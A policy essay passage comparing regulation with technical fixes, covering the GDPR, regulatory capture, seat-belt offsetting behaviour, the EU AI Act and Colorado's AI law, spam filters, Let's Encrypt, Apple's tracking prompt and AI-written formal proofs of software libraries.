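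Under the GDPR, large vendors to websites did better than small ones, at least for a time. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising vendors.

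Lawmakers could reduce the GDPR's bias against small developers without giving up on privacy, for example by offering them standard code and free legal guidance, or by exempting those that collect very little data. If those measures worked, the burden on small firms would suggest a flaw in the rule's design rather than in the decision to regulate.

### Do large firms want the rules?

If a rule hurts small firms more than large ones, large firms may have asked for it. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, and that control over the entry of new rivals is one of the things they most want from government. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since it was created in 1938.

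Stigler treated regulation as something that politicians supply and industries demand. A rule that raises fares by a few dollars may be worth millions to each airline, so the airlines organise, offer politicians votes and money, and get the rule, while each passenger loses too little to fight it. An industry can also capture an agency without bribery, simply because the agency hears from the industry every day and rarely from the public.

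Capture theory does not hold in every case. In 1978 Congress ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares, although most large airlines opposed the change. Nor does a firm's benefit from a rule prove capture, since the firm may have opposed the rule. Google and Facebook gained market share after the GDPR, but large American technology companies had lobbied hard to weaken it.

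Companies may change their attitude to a rule once they have paid to comply with it. In March 2019 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for more countries to adopt rules like the GDPR. Stigler would expect this from a company that can afford lawyers more easily than its future rivals can, but a company might also do it because it would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. One would have to look at the details a company lobbies for to tell which motive is stronger, since a firm that mainly wants uniform rules has no reason to oppose an exemption for small competitors.

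### Seat belts and careless drivers

Claims that a rule backfired are sometimes wrong or greatly exaggerated. The best-known example concerns the safety equipment that the United States required in new cars from the late 1960s, including seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse on impact. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without this equipment.

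In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that car safety rules had not reduced deaths. He reasoned that a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, and so will drive faster or less attentively. Economists call this offsetting behaviour, or the Peltzman effect. He used data from the years before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and the actual number was about the same. Some of his data also suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers had become more careless.

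People do sometimes take more risks when they are better protected. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found that professional stock-car racers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. But racers win by taking risks and know exactly how well their cars protect them, whereas an ordinary commuter saves a few minutes at most by driving recklessly.

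Peltzman's method required predicting how many people would have died without the regulations, which was difficult because roads, drinking habits and the number of young drivers were all changing. A somewhat different prediction would have shown a substantial effect instead of none. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior*, examined a longer period and concluded that the equipment protected people much more than any change in driving endangered them.

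Seat-belt laws later provided a better test. Few Americans wore their belts until states began to require it in the mid-1980s, and the states acted at different times, so researchers could compare them. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that greater belt use reduced total traffic deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless, which would have increased deaths among people outside the car, such as pedestrians.

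In 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The estimate takes the number of crashes as given, so it would miss any crashes that belts caused by making drivers careless. It also counts lives saved by belts that people would have bought and worn without a law. But even a much smaller figure would make seat belt laws a great success, since putting on a belt takes only a few seconds.

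Simple arithmetic could have raised doubts about a complete offset. A lap-and-shoulder belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of dying in a crash by about 45%. Belt wearers would need to have about 82% more serious crashes to die as often as before (1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.82), and hardly anyone drives that much worse because they are wearing a belt. Peltzman's original claim was less extreme, because most people in his period didn't wear their belts and the safety equipment as a whole reduced the risk by less. A 20% increase in crashes would have been enough to cancel its benefit.

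Anyone who claims that another rule backfires should likewise be able to say how much behaviour would have to change to cancel the benefit, and why people would change it that much. The economist Albert Hirschman showed in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) that opponents of reform had been predicting perverse results for two centuries, about changes as different as universal suffrage and welfare payments. Some of those predictions were right, but opponents made them just as readily about reforms that did not backfire. People take more risks in response to a safety rule only if they notice that they are safer. A driver can feel a seat belt, but few drivers know whether their steering column would collapse in a crash, so it is unlikely to make them drive faster.

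## Rules that the technology overtakes

A steering column does much the same job today as it did in 1968, so a safety rule about it can stay useful for decades. Software, by contrast, may have changed before a rule about it takes effect, but if lawmakers wait to see how it develops, it may be too late to change much.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government could easily steer a new technology but does not know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so many jobs, investments and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time people understood the damage from exhaust fumes, they had built suburbs where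 it was hard to live without a car.

Collingridge advised governments to favour decisions they could easily reverse, and to keep looking for evidence that they had been wrong. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

### How a rule goes out of date

Lawmakers often cannot describe a harm precisely enough to forbid it, so they regulate something easier to recognise that usually accompanies it, such as a technique, a threshold or a use. The rule works as long as the two occur together.

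The 1991 US law on unwanted calls defines an automatic dialler by its use of a random or sequential number generator. Many telemarketers now dial from stored lists. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that equipment without such a generator falls outside the definition, though the law's restriction on recorded voices still applies. The 40-bit limit on exported encryption set a fixed threshold, and faster computers soon let almost anyone break the keys it allowed. South Korea's gaming curfew covered only online games on computers, and many children were soon playing on phones.

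A rule that specifies a technique or a number is the wrong tool when whatever lawmakers specify will be obsolete before anyone can enforce it. If they can keep the rule up to date, an outdated version is only a weak rule.

### Europe's AI Act and the chatbot

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by what people would use them for. It banned a few uses and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

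A general-purpose chatbot does not fit this scheme, because the same model can write a poem, rank job applicants or help someone break into a computer network. The European Parliament and the member states therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models before adopting the Act in 2024. The chapter's strictest duties, including testing models and reporting serious incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" required for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

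A common rule of thumb for estimating that number is

*training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters it takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵ and falls under the stricter duties, though it is unlikely to be much more dangerous.

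### Why computation is a poor measure of danger

Computation has advantages as a first test. A developer can estimate it before training starts, an inspector can compare the estimate with the bills for chips and electricity, and models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. The test also spares small developers, who cannot afford that much computation.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halves every year, a model with the abilities of one that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 would take about an eighth as many in 2026, well below the threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a finished model spend longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the computation used in training. And a model's danger depends on what it has learned and who can use it. A fairly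 small model trained on the genetics of viruses could be more dangerous in that field than a much larger chatbot.

As chips get cheaper, more models cross the regulatory threshold. Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months.

These trends require opposite changes to the threshold. The Commission would have to lower it as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, or raise it as the leading models grow if the aim is to cover only those. The Act is closer to the second aim because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but a model that could help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous after a competitor releases a better one.

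The threshold only creates a presumption, which a company can contest, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as how many people use it. Regulators can reasonably use the threshold to choose which models to examine first, but it is a bad basis for ignoring the rest.

### The high-risk duties arrive late

The duties for high-risk uses have had a different problem, which is delay. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package known as the AI Omnibus, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the duties would have begun.

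| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

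The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that were slow to set up their supervising authorities. Standards set out in detail how a company can meet a general duty, and without them many companies would have had to guess. This was mostly an administrative failure, so it is weak evidence that AI moves too fast for law. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the delay did not apply to existing bans or to the duties for general-purpose models.

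The delay could take away more than sixteen months of protection, because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Many companies will lose the exemption when they update their software, but the exemption still gives them a reason to launch early and put off improvements. It also makes Collingridge's second problem part of the law, because the systems people already rely on will be the last to come under the rules.

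### Colorado replaces a law before it starts

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in the United States in May 2024. Its structure came from the European Act, as Priebe and Riley (2026) observe, with a duty of care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments for systems that affect decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. The governor, Jared Polis, signed it despite "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators later moved the law's start date from February 2026 to 30 June.

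Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, claiming that the law was too vague and violated free speech, and the federal Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The state temporarily agreed not to enforce the law. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the state did so because a replacement already seemed likely, and that the agreement was not a judgment on xAI's arguments. A working group convened by Polis had negotiated the replacement, and the legislature passed it quickly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records the first committee vote on 5 May and the last vote on 12 May. Polis signed the bill two days later.

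The new law drops the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of care, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* notes. Instead, an organisation must tell people when it uses an automated system to help make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must explain the system's role within 30 days, and they can ask for a human to review the decision and correct factual errors in their data.

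PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its real-world outcomes, which is half right. The definition covers any computation on personal data that produces a score or recommendation, so it should not go out of date when AI methods change. It is also harder to escape than New York's audit law, because it covers any system with more than a trivial influence on a decision. But a bad outcome only triggers an explanation and a chance of review, and the law does not require the decision itself to be fair. A company could send a vague letter and have an employee confirm every rejection with little thought.

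By 20 November 2026, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) had described the original law as "never implemented". Its replacement is due to start on 1 January 2027. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then, and was taking comments on a draft until 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Enforcement may start even later. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the state's agreement with xAI also covers any replacement law and lasts until the court rules on a request from xAI to block enforcement. xAI has 28 days after the rules are final to make that request.

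Industry opposition, the lawsuit and pressure from Washington explain Colorado's retreat from its 2024 law better than changes in technology do. Software that scores job applicants did much the same work in 2026 as in 2024. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the retreat to growing concern about overregulation, and treats Europe's agreement to delay as another sign of that concern.

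### Should lawmakers wait?

Some lawyers think legislatures should rarely write rules for a particular technology. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general law of fraud, contract and negligence can already handle most harms from AI, because judges can apply it to new facts without having to predict them. Lawmakers who act early have to guess how a technology will develop. Dickinson also sees people repeatedly admiring an invention, coming to fear it and then restricting it, from the printing press to comic books and video games. Early rules may lock in an immature design or drive out small firms. Dickinson notes that the small network Bluesky stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required social media companies to verify users' ages.

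The history is less convincing because the fears about novels and comic books turned out to be exaggerated. Lead in petrol is a counterexample. Doctors warned about it in the 1920s, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. General law also works only if victims can find out who harmed them and sue. An applicant rejected by a biased program can use ordinary discrimination law, but may never learn that a program was involved. Colorado's notices could help with that, so a narrow new rule may sometimes make existing law usable.

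The case against withholding regulation is most urgent for harms that cannot be undone. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win a race in AI. He argues that a lead gained this way would not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that the lack of oversight would make it easier to launch cyberattacks and develop biological weapons, and could eventually leave people unable to control the most powerful systems.

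Abiri's evidence is also a problem for his own side. If abilities spread between countries within months, a safety rule in one country may only briefly delay a danger that comes from another. That favours international agreement, or defences that work whoever builds the model, over national rules alone. Abiri adds that good rules often help innovation, but much of the research on this concerns environmental standards. The collapse in new phone apps after Europe's privacy law suggests the result may not carry over to software.

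The two arguments conflict less directly than their titles suggest. Abiri objects to giving up safeguards for speed, and Dickinson to writing special rules before anyone understands the problem. They disagree about harms too large for a court to put right afterwards. Dickinson's preference for judges makes sense for a false statement by a chatbot, which a court can correct and compensate, but it offers much less protection against an engineered epidemic.

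### Ways to keep a rule current

Lawmakers can try to act early and make the rule easy to adjust. One method is to regulate the outcome and leave the technique open. Europe's new ban on AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent doesn't specify a model size or method. It covers systems built for that purpose, and systems that can easily be made to produce such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble sets the best current practice as the benchmark for safeguards, so the standard should rise as methods improve.

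Under this method, a company cannot be sure in advance that its safeguards are good enough, and a regulator has to judge each system separately. The method also needs an outcome that people can recognise. People can usually recognise a fake nude photograph, but they cannot tell from a single rejected job application whether a system is biased.

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a rule unless lawmakers renew it. This makes them look at the evidence again, but it also gives lobbyists regular chances to kill a useful rule, and companies may not invest in complying with a rule that could soon expire. The effect of an expiry date also depends on what happens if nobody acts. The European Commission's powers to update the AI Act last five years but renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, so they are likely to continue whether or not anyone reviews them. In Colorado, the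 attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before taking them to court. This requirement lasts only until 2030, so companies lose that protection if nobody acts.

In a regulatory sandbox, companies test new products under an official's supervision for a limited time before selling them. Officials can learn how a technology works before they have to enforce rules on it. But supervision takes up scarce expert staff, participating firms may gain an advantage over others, and a company may behave better while an official is watching. The law firm VdA notes that the AI Omnibus also postponed each EU country's deadline for having an AI sandbox to 2 August 2027. A country that opens its sandbox on that date will have four months to learn from it before the first high-risk duties begin.

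Legislators can also delegate updates to an agency. The Commission may change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Delegation is faster than legislation, but it gives elected lawmakers less control over the result, and companies find it harder to plan when an agency can change the threshold.

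An agency may also leave the power unused. Dickinson describes how procedural requirements and the risk of lawsuits have made American agencies reluctant to update their rules, a problem that lawyers call ossification. In Europe, the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and governments had called for a new threshold but that the Commission had not committed to one. The Omnibus left the threshold unchanged.

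### When to wait and when to act early

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a new technology has a one-in-four chance of doing €10 million of harm a year for ten years. A rule costs €3 million a year and prevents all the harm if the government adopts it now. After two years, everyone will know whether the technology is harmful. The table gives the average total cost in millions of euros, first if a late rule works as well as an early one, and then if the technology is so entrenched by then that a late rule prevents only half the remaining harm.

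| Response | Late rule fully effective | Late rule half effective |
|---|---|---|
| Never regulate | 25 | 25 |
| Wait two years, then regulate if harmful | 11 | 21 |
| Regulate now, repeal after two years if harmless | 12 | 12 |
| Regulate now and never repeal | 30 | 30 |

Waiting is slightly better if the government can still fix the problem later. If it can't, acting early is much better, but only if the government repeals a rule that proves unnecessary. An early rule that nobody repeals is worse than having no rule.

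The example assumes that people learn equally fast either way, which is often false. A strict early rule can keep a product off the market and so hide both its benefits and its harms. A duty to keep records or report accidents instead produces the information that lawmakers lack.

Fast change is a good reason to delay a rule when victims can get compensation, existing law already covers most of the harm, and companies replace their products so often that a later rule would soon reach nearly all of them. Website layouts meet all three conditions. When the harm is permanent or nobody can take the product back, fast change is a good reason to hurry. For example, a developer who publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

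Early rules should also be easy to undo, and repealing a rule does not always undo its effects. If a government abolishes a duty to report accidents, companies stop sending reports. But the weak encryption that American export rules encouraged was still putting websites at risk fifteen years after the government relaxed those rules.

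## Changing the technology instead of the law

The physicist Alvin Weinberg argued in 1967 that technical engineering could work better than social engineering, according to Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* He thought a quick fix could at least relieve an urgent problem while people worked out a fuller solution. Changing a device is often easier than changing the habits of everyone who uses it, but it is hard to know beforehand which problems engineers can solve.

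### Three rules for a technical fix

Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed a test in the journal *Nature* in December 2008. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, reproduces their wording, which comes to this:

- The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
- People must be able to judge its effects by criteria that few would dispute.
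- Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson compared vaccination with teaching children to read. Vaccination's effectiveness comes mostly from the vaccine itself, so it protects people even where clinics are badly run. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they wrote that vaccines succeed in the United States despite "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". People can count cases of a disease, which helps doctors, schools, insurers and manufacturers agree on what to do. Researchers have also had more than two centuries to improve vaccines. The results of reading lessons depend on the teacher, the class and the child's home. Sarewitz and Nelson thought that no teaching method had achieved lasting dominance, and that there was no compelling evidence that results had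 improved even over a century.

The contrast between vaccination and reading instruction is a little too neat. Many reading researchers would say that strong evidence supports teaching children how letters correspond to sounds. But even the best method needs a capable teacher in every classroom, while a nurse can give a good vaccine in a minute. Vaccination also relies partly on the law, since American states require it for school.

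The two authors applied their rules to climate change and recommended research on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. That recommendation has not held up well so far. The cost of solar power fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, while air capture still removes only tiny amounts. Governments subsidised solar power heavily and spent much less on air capture, so the comparison is not fair, but it is still a reason to treat the rules as a rough guide. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) suggest using them to screen technologies as one part of choosing a policy, which seems reasonable.

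### Spam

Unsolicited email is a large negative externality. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in 2012 that spam cost American firms and consumers about $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide.

Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in 2003. It forbids false sender information and deceptive subject lines, and requires senders of commercial email to identify it as advertising, give a postal address and offer a way to opt out. Senders must stop within ten business days of an opt-out request. The Act does not require permission before the first message, and it overrode a stricter California law that would have required it. People who receive spam cannot sue under the Act, but internet providers can.

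Legitimate companies mostly added an unsubscribe link, which was a real improvement, but spammers mostly ignored the law. Filtering companies estimated that spam made up a little over half of all email when Congress passed the Act and almost 90% in 2010. The Act did not stop spam from growing, though spam might have grown even faster without it.

Congress had also asked the FTC to consider a national do-not-email list modelled on the one for phone calls. The agency advised against it in 2004, reasoning that spammers could hide their identities too easily for anyone to enforce the list, and might use it as a directory of working addresses. It recommended that the industry first find a way to authenticate senders.

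The industry eventually adopted three standards for checking which domain an email comes from. SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature, which the recipient's mail service checks against a key that the domain's owner has published. DMARC lets the owner tell mail services how to handle messages that fail these checks, such as by rejecting them. A spammer can still register a new domain and sign everything correctly, but the mail service can then trace the spam to that domain, give it a bad reputation, and block it.

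Learned filters judge the message itself. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularised a simple version, which counts how often each word appears in spam and in wanted mail. The filter starts with the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by a ratio for each word:

*odds of spam = starting odds × (how common word 1 is in spam ÷ how common it is in wanted mail) × (the same for word 2) × …*

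Suppose a message is equally likely to be spam or wanted mail. A word that appears in 5% of spam but 0.1% of wanted mail multiplies the odds of spam by 50. A second word that appears in 4% of spam and 1% of wanted mail multiplies them by 4, which brings the odds to 200 to 1, or a probability of about 99.5%. If the message also contains the name of the recipient's street, which appears in 0.1% of spam and 5% of wanted mail, the odds drop to 4 to 1 and a cautious filter might deliver it. Modern filters use far more than words, but they learn in a similar way from the messages people report. When spammers change their spelling, the filter can adjust within hours without a legislature having to amend a definition.

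Filters also reduce spammers' income. In 2008 Chris Kanich and colleagues took over part of a network of hijacked computers and watched it send almost 350 million advertisements for a pharmacy. These led to 28 attempted purchases of just under $100 each, which would have brought in less than $8 per million messages. A filter that lets through half as much spam roughly halves that revenue, even if nobody identifies the spammer.

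In 2015 Google reported that less than 0.1% of the messages in an average Gmail inbox were spam, and that its filter misfiled under 0.05% of wanted mail. Spam still made up nearly half of all email in 2024, according to the security company Kaspersky, but most people saw little of it. Spam fits the Sarewitz–Nelson rules well because filters intercept messages before they reach the reader, most readers agree on what counts as spam in most cases, and email already had common technical standards to build on.

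Law did contribute, as when Microsoft used a court order in 2011 to shut down one of the largest spam networks. Payment networks also made it harder for spammers to collect money. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to authenticate them and to act within two days on requests to unsubscribe from marketing. That deadline is much shorter than the Act's, and Google can enforce it by refusing to deliver the mail. Google says its users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%.

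### Encrypting the web

Encryption for connections between browsers and websites dates from the 1990s, when American export rules weakened it. Twenty years later, most page loads still did not use it.

Much of the obstacle was inconvenience. A website needs a certificate, a file in which a trusted organisation confirms that a particular encryption key belongs to that site. Owners usually had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it. In December 2015 a non-profit organisation called Let's Encrypt began offering certificates free to the public. Its process is automatic:

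1. Software on the website's server asks for a certificate.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random code and asks the server to publish it at a particular address on the site.
3. Let's Encrypt looks up the address. If it finds the code, whoever made the request evidently controls the site.
4. It issues a certificate that lasts 90 days, and the server's software repeats the process before the certificate expires.

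Browser makers pressured websites to encrypt their pages. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for a password or card number, and in July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page. Let's Encrypt has published the following figures from Firefox users.

| Date | Share of page loads using encryption |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | 39% |
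| End of 2016 | 46% |
| End of 2017 | 67% |
| End of 2018 | 77% |
| February 2020 | 81% |

These figures don't distinguish the effect of free certificates from that of the warnings. Encryption was already spreading, partly because Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 had shown how much traffic intelligence agencies collected, and Google had favoured encrypted sites slightly in its search results since 2014. The US government had also ordered its own agencies to encrypt their public websites by the end of 2016. But combining free certificates with warnings made sense, because a warning would have been hard on small sites while certificates cost money and effort, and many owners would never have bothered with a free certificate if their visitors had noticed no difference.

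Let's Encrypt was also cheap to run. In early 2020 it served about 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and a budget of $3.35 million, less than two cents per site. To require every website in the world to encrypt its traffic, dozens of legislatures would have had to pass laws, and enforcing them would have required finding the sites' owners.

Success was easy to measure because a page load either uses encryption or does not. But encryption protects data only on the way to a website and does not limit what the website does with it afterwards. A fraudster can get a free certificate for a fake bank's website as easily as anyone else, and most phishing sites now have one. People who had learned to take the padlock symbol as a sign of honesty could therefore be worse off, which was one reason Google removed the padlock from Chrome in 2023.

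### Apple's tracking prompt

European law has long required apps to ask before tracking people, but most apps ignored it. In April 2021 Apple made iPhone apps ask, through a framework called App Tracking Transparency. An app that wants to track someone across other companies' apps and websites must show a standard prompt asking them to allow or refuse. If they refuse, the phone withholds its advertising identifier, a random number that lets different companies recognise the same device, and the app receives a row of zeros instead.

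In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) compared two versions of each of 1,759 iPhone apps from the British store, one from before the change and one updated since. They examined each app's code, then opened the app on a phone for 30 seconds and recorded the data it sent. The analysis failed for 74 apps, leaving 1,685.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent the advertising identifier | 26.0% | 0% |
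| Average number of tracking libraries in an app | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average number of tracking addresses contacted at first opening | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Apps that sent the phone's model | 60.2% | 74.5% |

The researchers had set the second phone to refuse all tracking, so the fall to zero shows that the block works when someone uses it. How much tracking stopped in practice depends on how many people refuse, and the study cites early estimates of 60% to 95%. If refusals were spread evenly across apps, about 1% to 10% of app installations would still send the identifier, compared with 26% before. That would be a much bigger change than anyone found in Android apps after the GDPR.

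The other rows show why tracking did not end. A company can recognise a phone by combining ordinary details about it, which is called fingerprinting. Suppose one phone in 20 is the same model, one in 10 runs the same software version and one in 5 uses the same carrier. If these details are independent, only one phone in 1,000 shares all three, and a household's internet address will often narrow that down to one. Apple's rules forbid fingerprinting, but companies can do it on their own servers, where Apple cannot see it. Kollnig and colleagues found nine apps using an identifier that a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba had derived this way. They told Apple in November 2021. The following February, some of the apps were still fetching an identifier, and others had begun to encrypt the exchange so that outsiders couldn't read it.

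Apple also required apps to display a label listing the data they collect, but the study found these labels much less reliable. Of the apps labeled as collecting no data, 80.2% contained at least one tracking library. Developers fill in the labels themselves, so they can formally comply with a false one.

Apple defines tracking as combining one company's data with data from other companies, so the definition leaves out what Apple learns from people's activity in its own services, including its App Store, where it sells advertising. Kollnig and colleagues found iPhones sending Apple several permanent identifiers that other developers could not get. Small data brokers lost the most from the change, which is good for privacy, but advertisers also moved some of their spending to Apple.

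France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy's fined it more than €98 million that December. Both objected that Apple's prompt did not satisfy European privacy law, so other developers had to ask for consent a second time. Neither opposed the aim of protecting privacy. Germany's Federal Cartel Office found that Apple's own apps got more favourable prompts than those of other developers, according to Reuters' *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026). In August 2026 the office closed the case without a fine and legally bound Apple to the changes the company had offered.

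Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *Apple ändert App-Tracking-Abfrage nach Druck des deutschen Bundeskartellamts* that Apple will remove the word "tracking" from the prompt in Germany and other European countries. Apple still maintains that its original rules were lawful. In *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, Dachwitz (2026) expects people to face longer and more complicated requests. In *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, Reuter (2026) calls the decision absurd and points out that newspaper publishers, who earn money from advertising, had pushed for the case. The complaint about unequal treatment was still reasonable. Regulators could in principle have dealt with it by making Apple ask about its own advertising just as bluntly, which would have kept the protection and removed Apple's advantage.

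### Proofs that software cannot crash

Hackers often get into computers through programming mistakes, and ordinary testing can find only some of these mistakes. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program behaves as intended for every input. It used to take experts years, even for short programs such as seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026).

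Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much faster method. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem and had its AI model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are free code that other programs reuse. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests such code by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs.

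The project turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements that compiled test programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 2⁵⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, too many to test them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and a program called Rocq checked every step.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Nobody will read them, and nobody needs to, because people only have to trust the checker, which is small, and the statement it checks. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that AI suits this work because the checker rejects any nonsense a model writes, and the model tries again. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports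 that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

This case meets the Sarewitz–Nelson rules almost perfectly, at least for the mistakes the proofs cover. A program with a valid proof cannot make those mistakes under the stated conditions, the checker determines whether a proof is valid, and researchers had been improving proof checkers for decades. Regulating these libraries would have been difficult because volunteers maintain many of them and give them away. A government could still pay for proofs or favor verified software in its purchasing without writing a binding rule.

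EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes, however, that the no-crash guarantees apply only to 239 ways into the libraries and do not show that the libraries have no other bugs. The guarantees also assume a program that does one thing at a time, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Most servers and laptops use other chips. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that x86 is harder to model but far more common. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip's team published what it believes to be the first proof covering a complete Linux program on x86.

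A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. For example, an online shop might show one customer another customer's invoices. Engineers call this a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) says such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. A proof that the shop's software never crashes would not rule out logic bugs.

To rule out logic bugs, somebody has to state exactly what the program should do, and Tolmach and Klaus think this is now the hard part. They cite a test in which AI models wrote formal descriptions of existing systems. The descriptions scored close to 100% for correct grammar but only about 46% for matching the real code. This problem is less serious for the 123 libraries, because the proofs concern the compiled code itself and the statements came from existing tests. But the proofs don't cover anything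 those tests left out. Each proof also covers only one version of a library, so someone has to repeat the work when the code changes. A repaired version protects only the people who install it.

### Political choices inside a design

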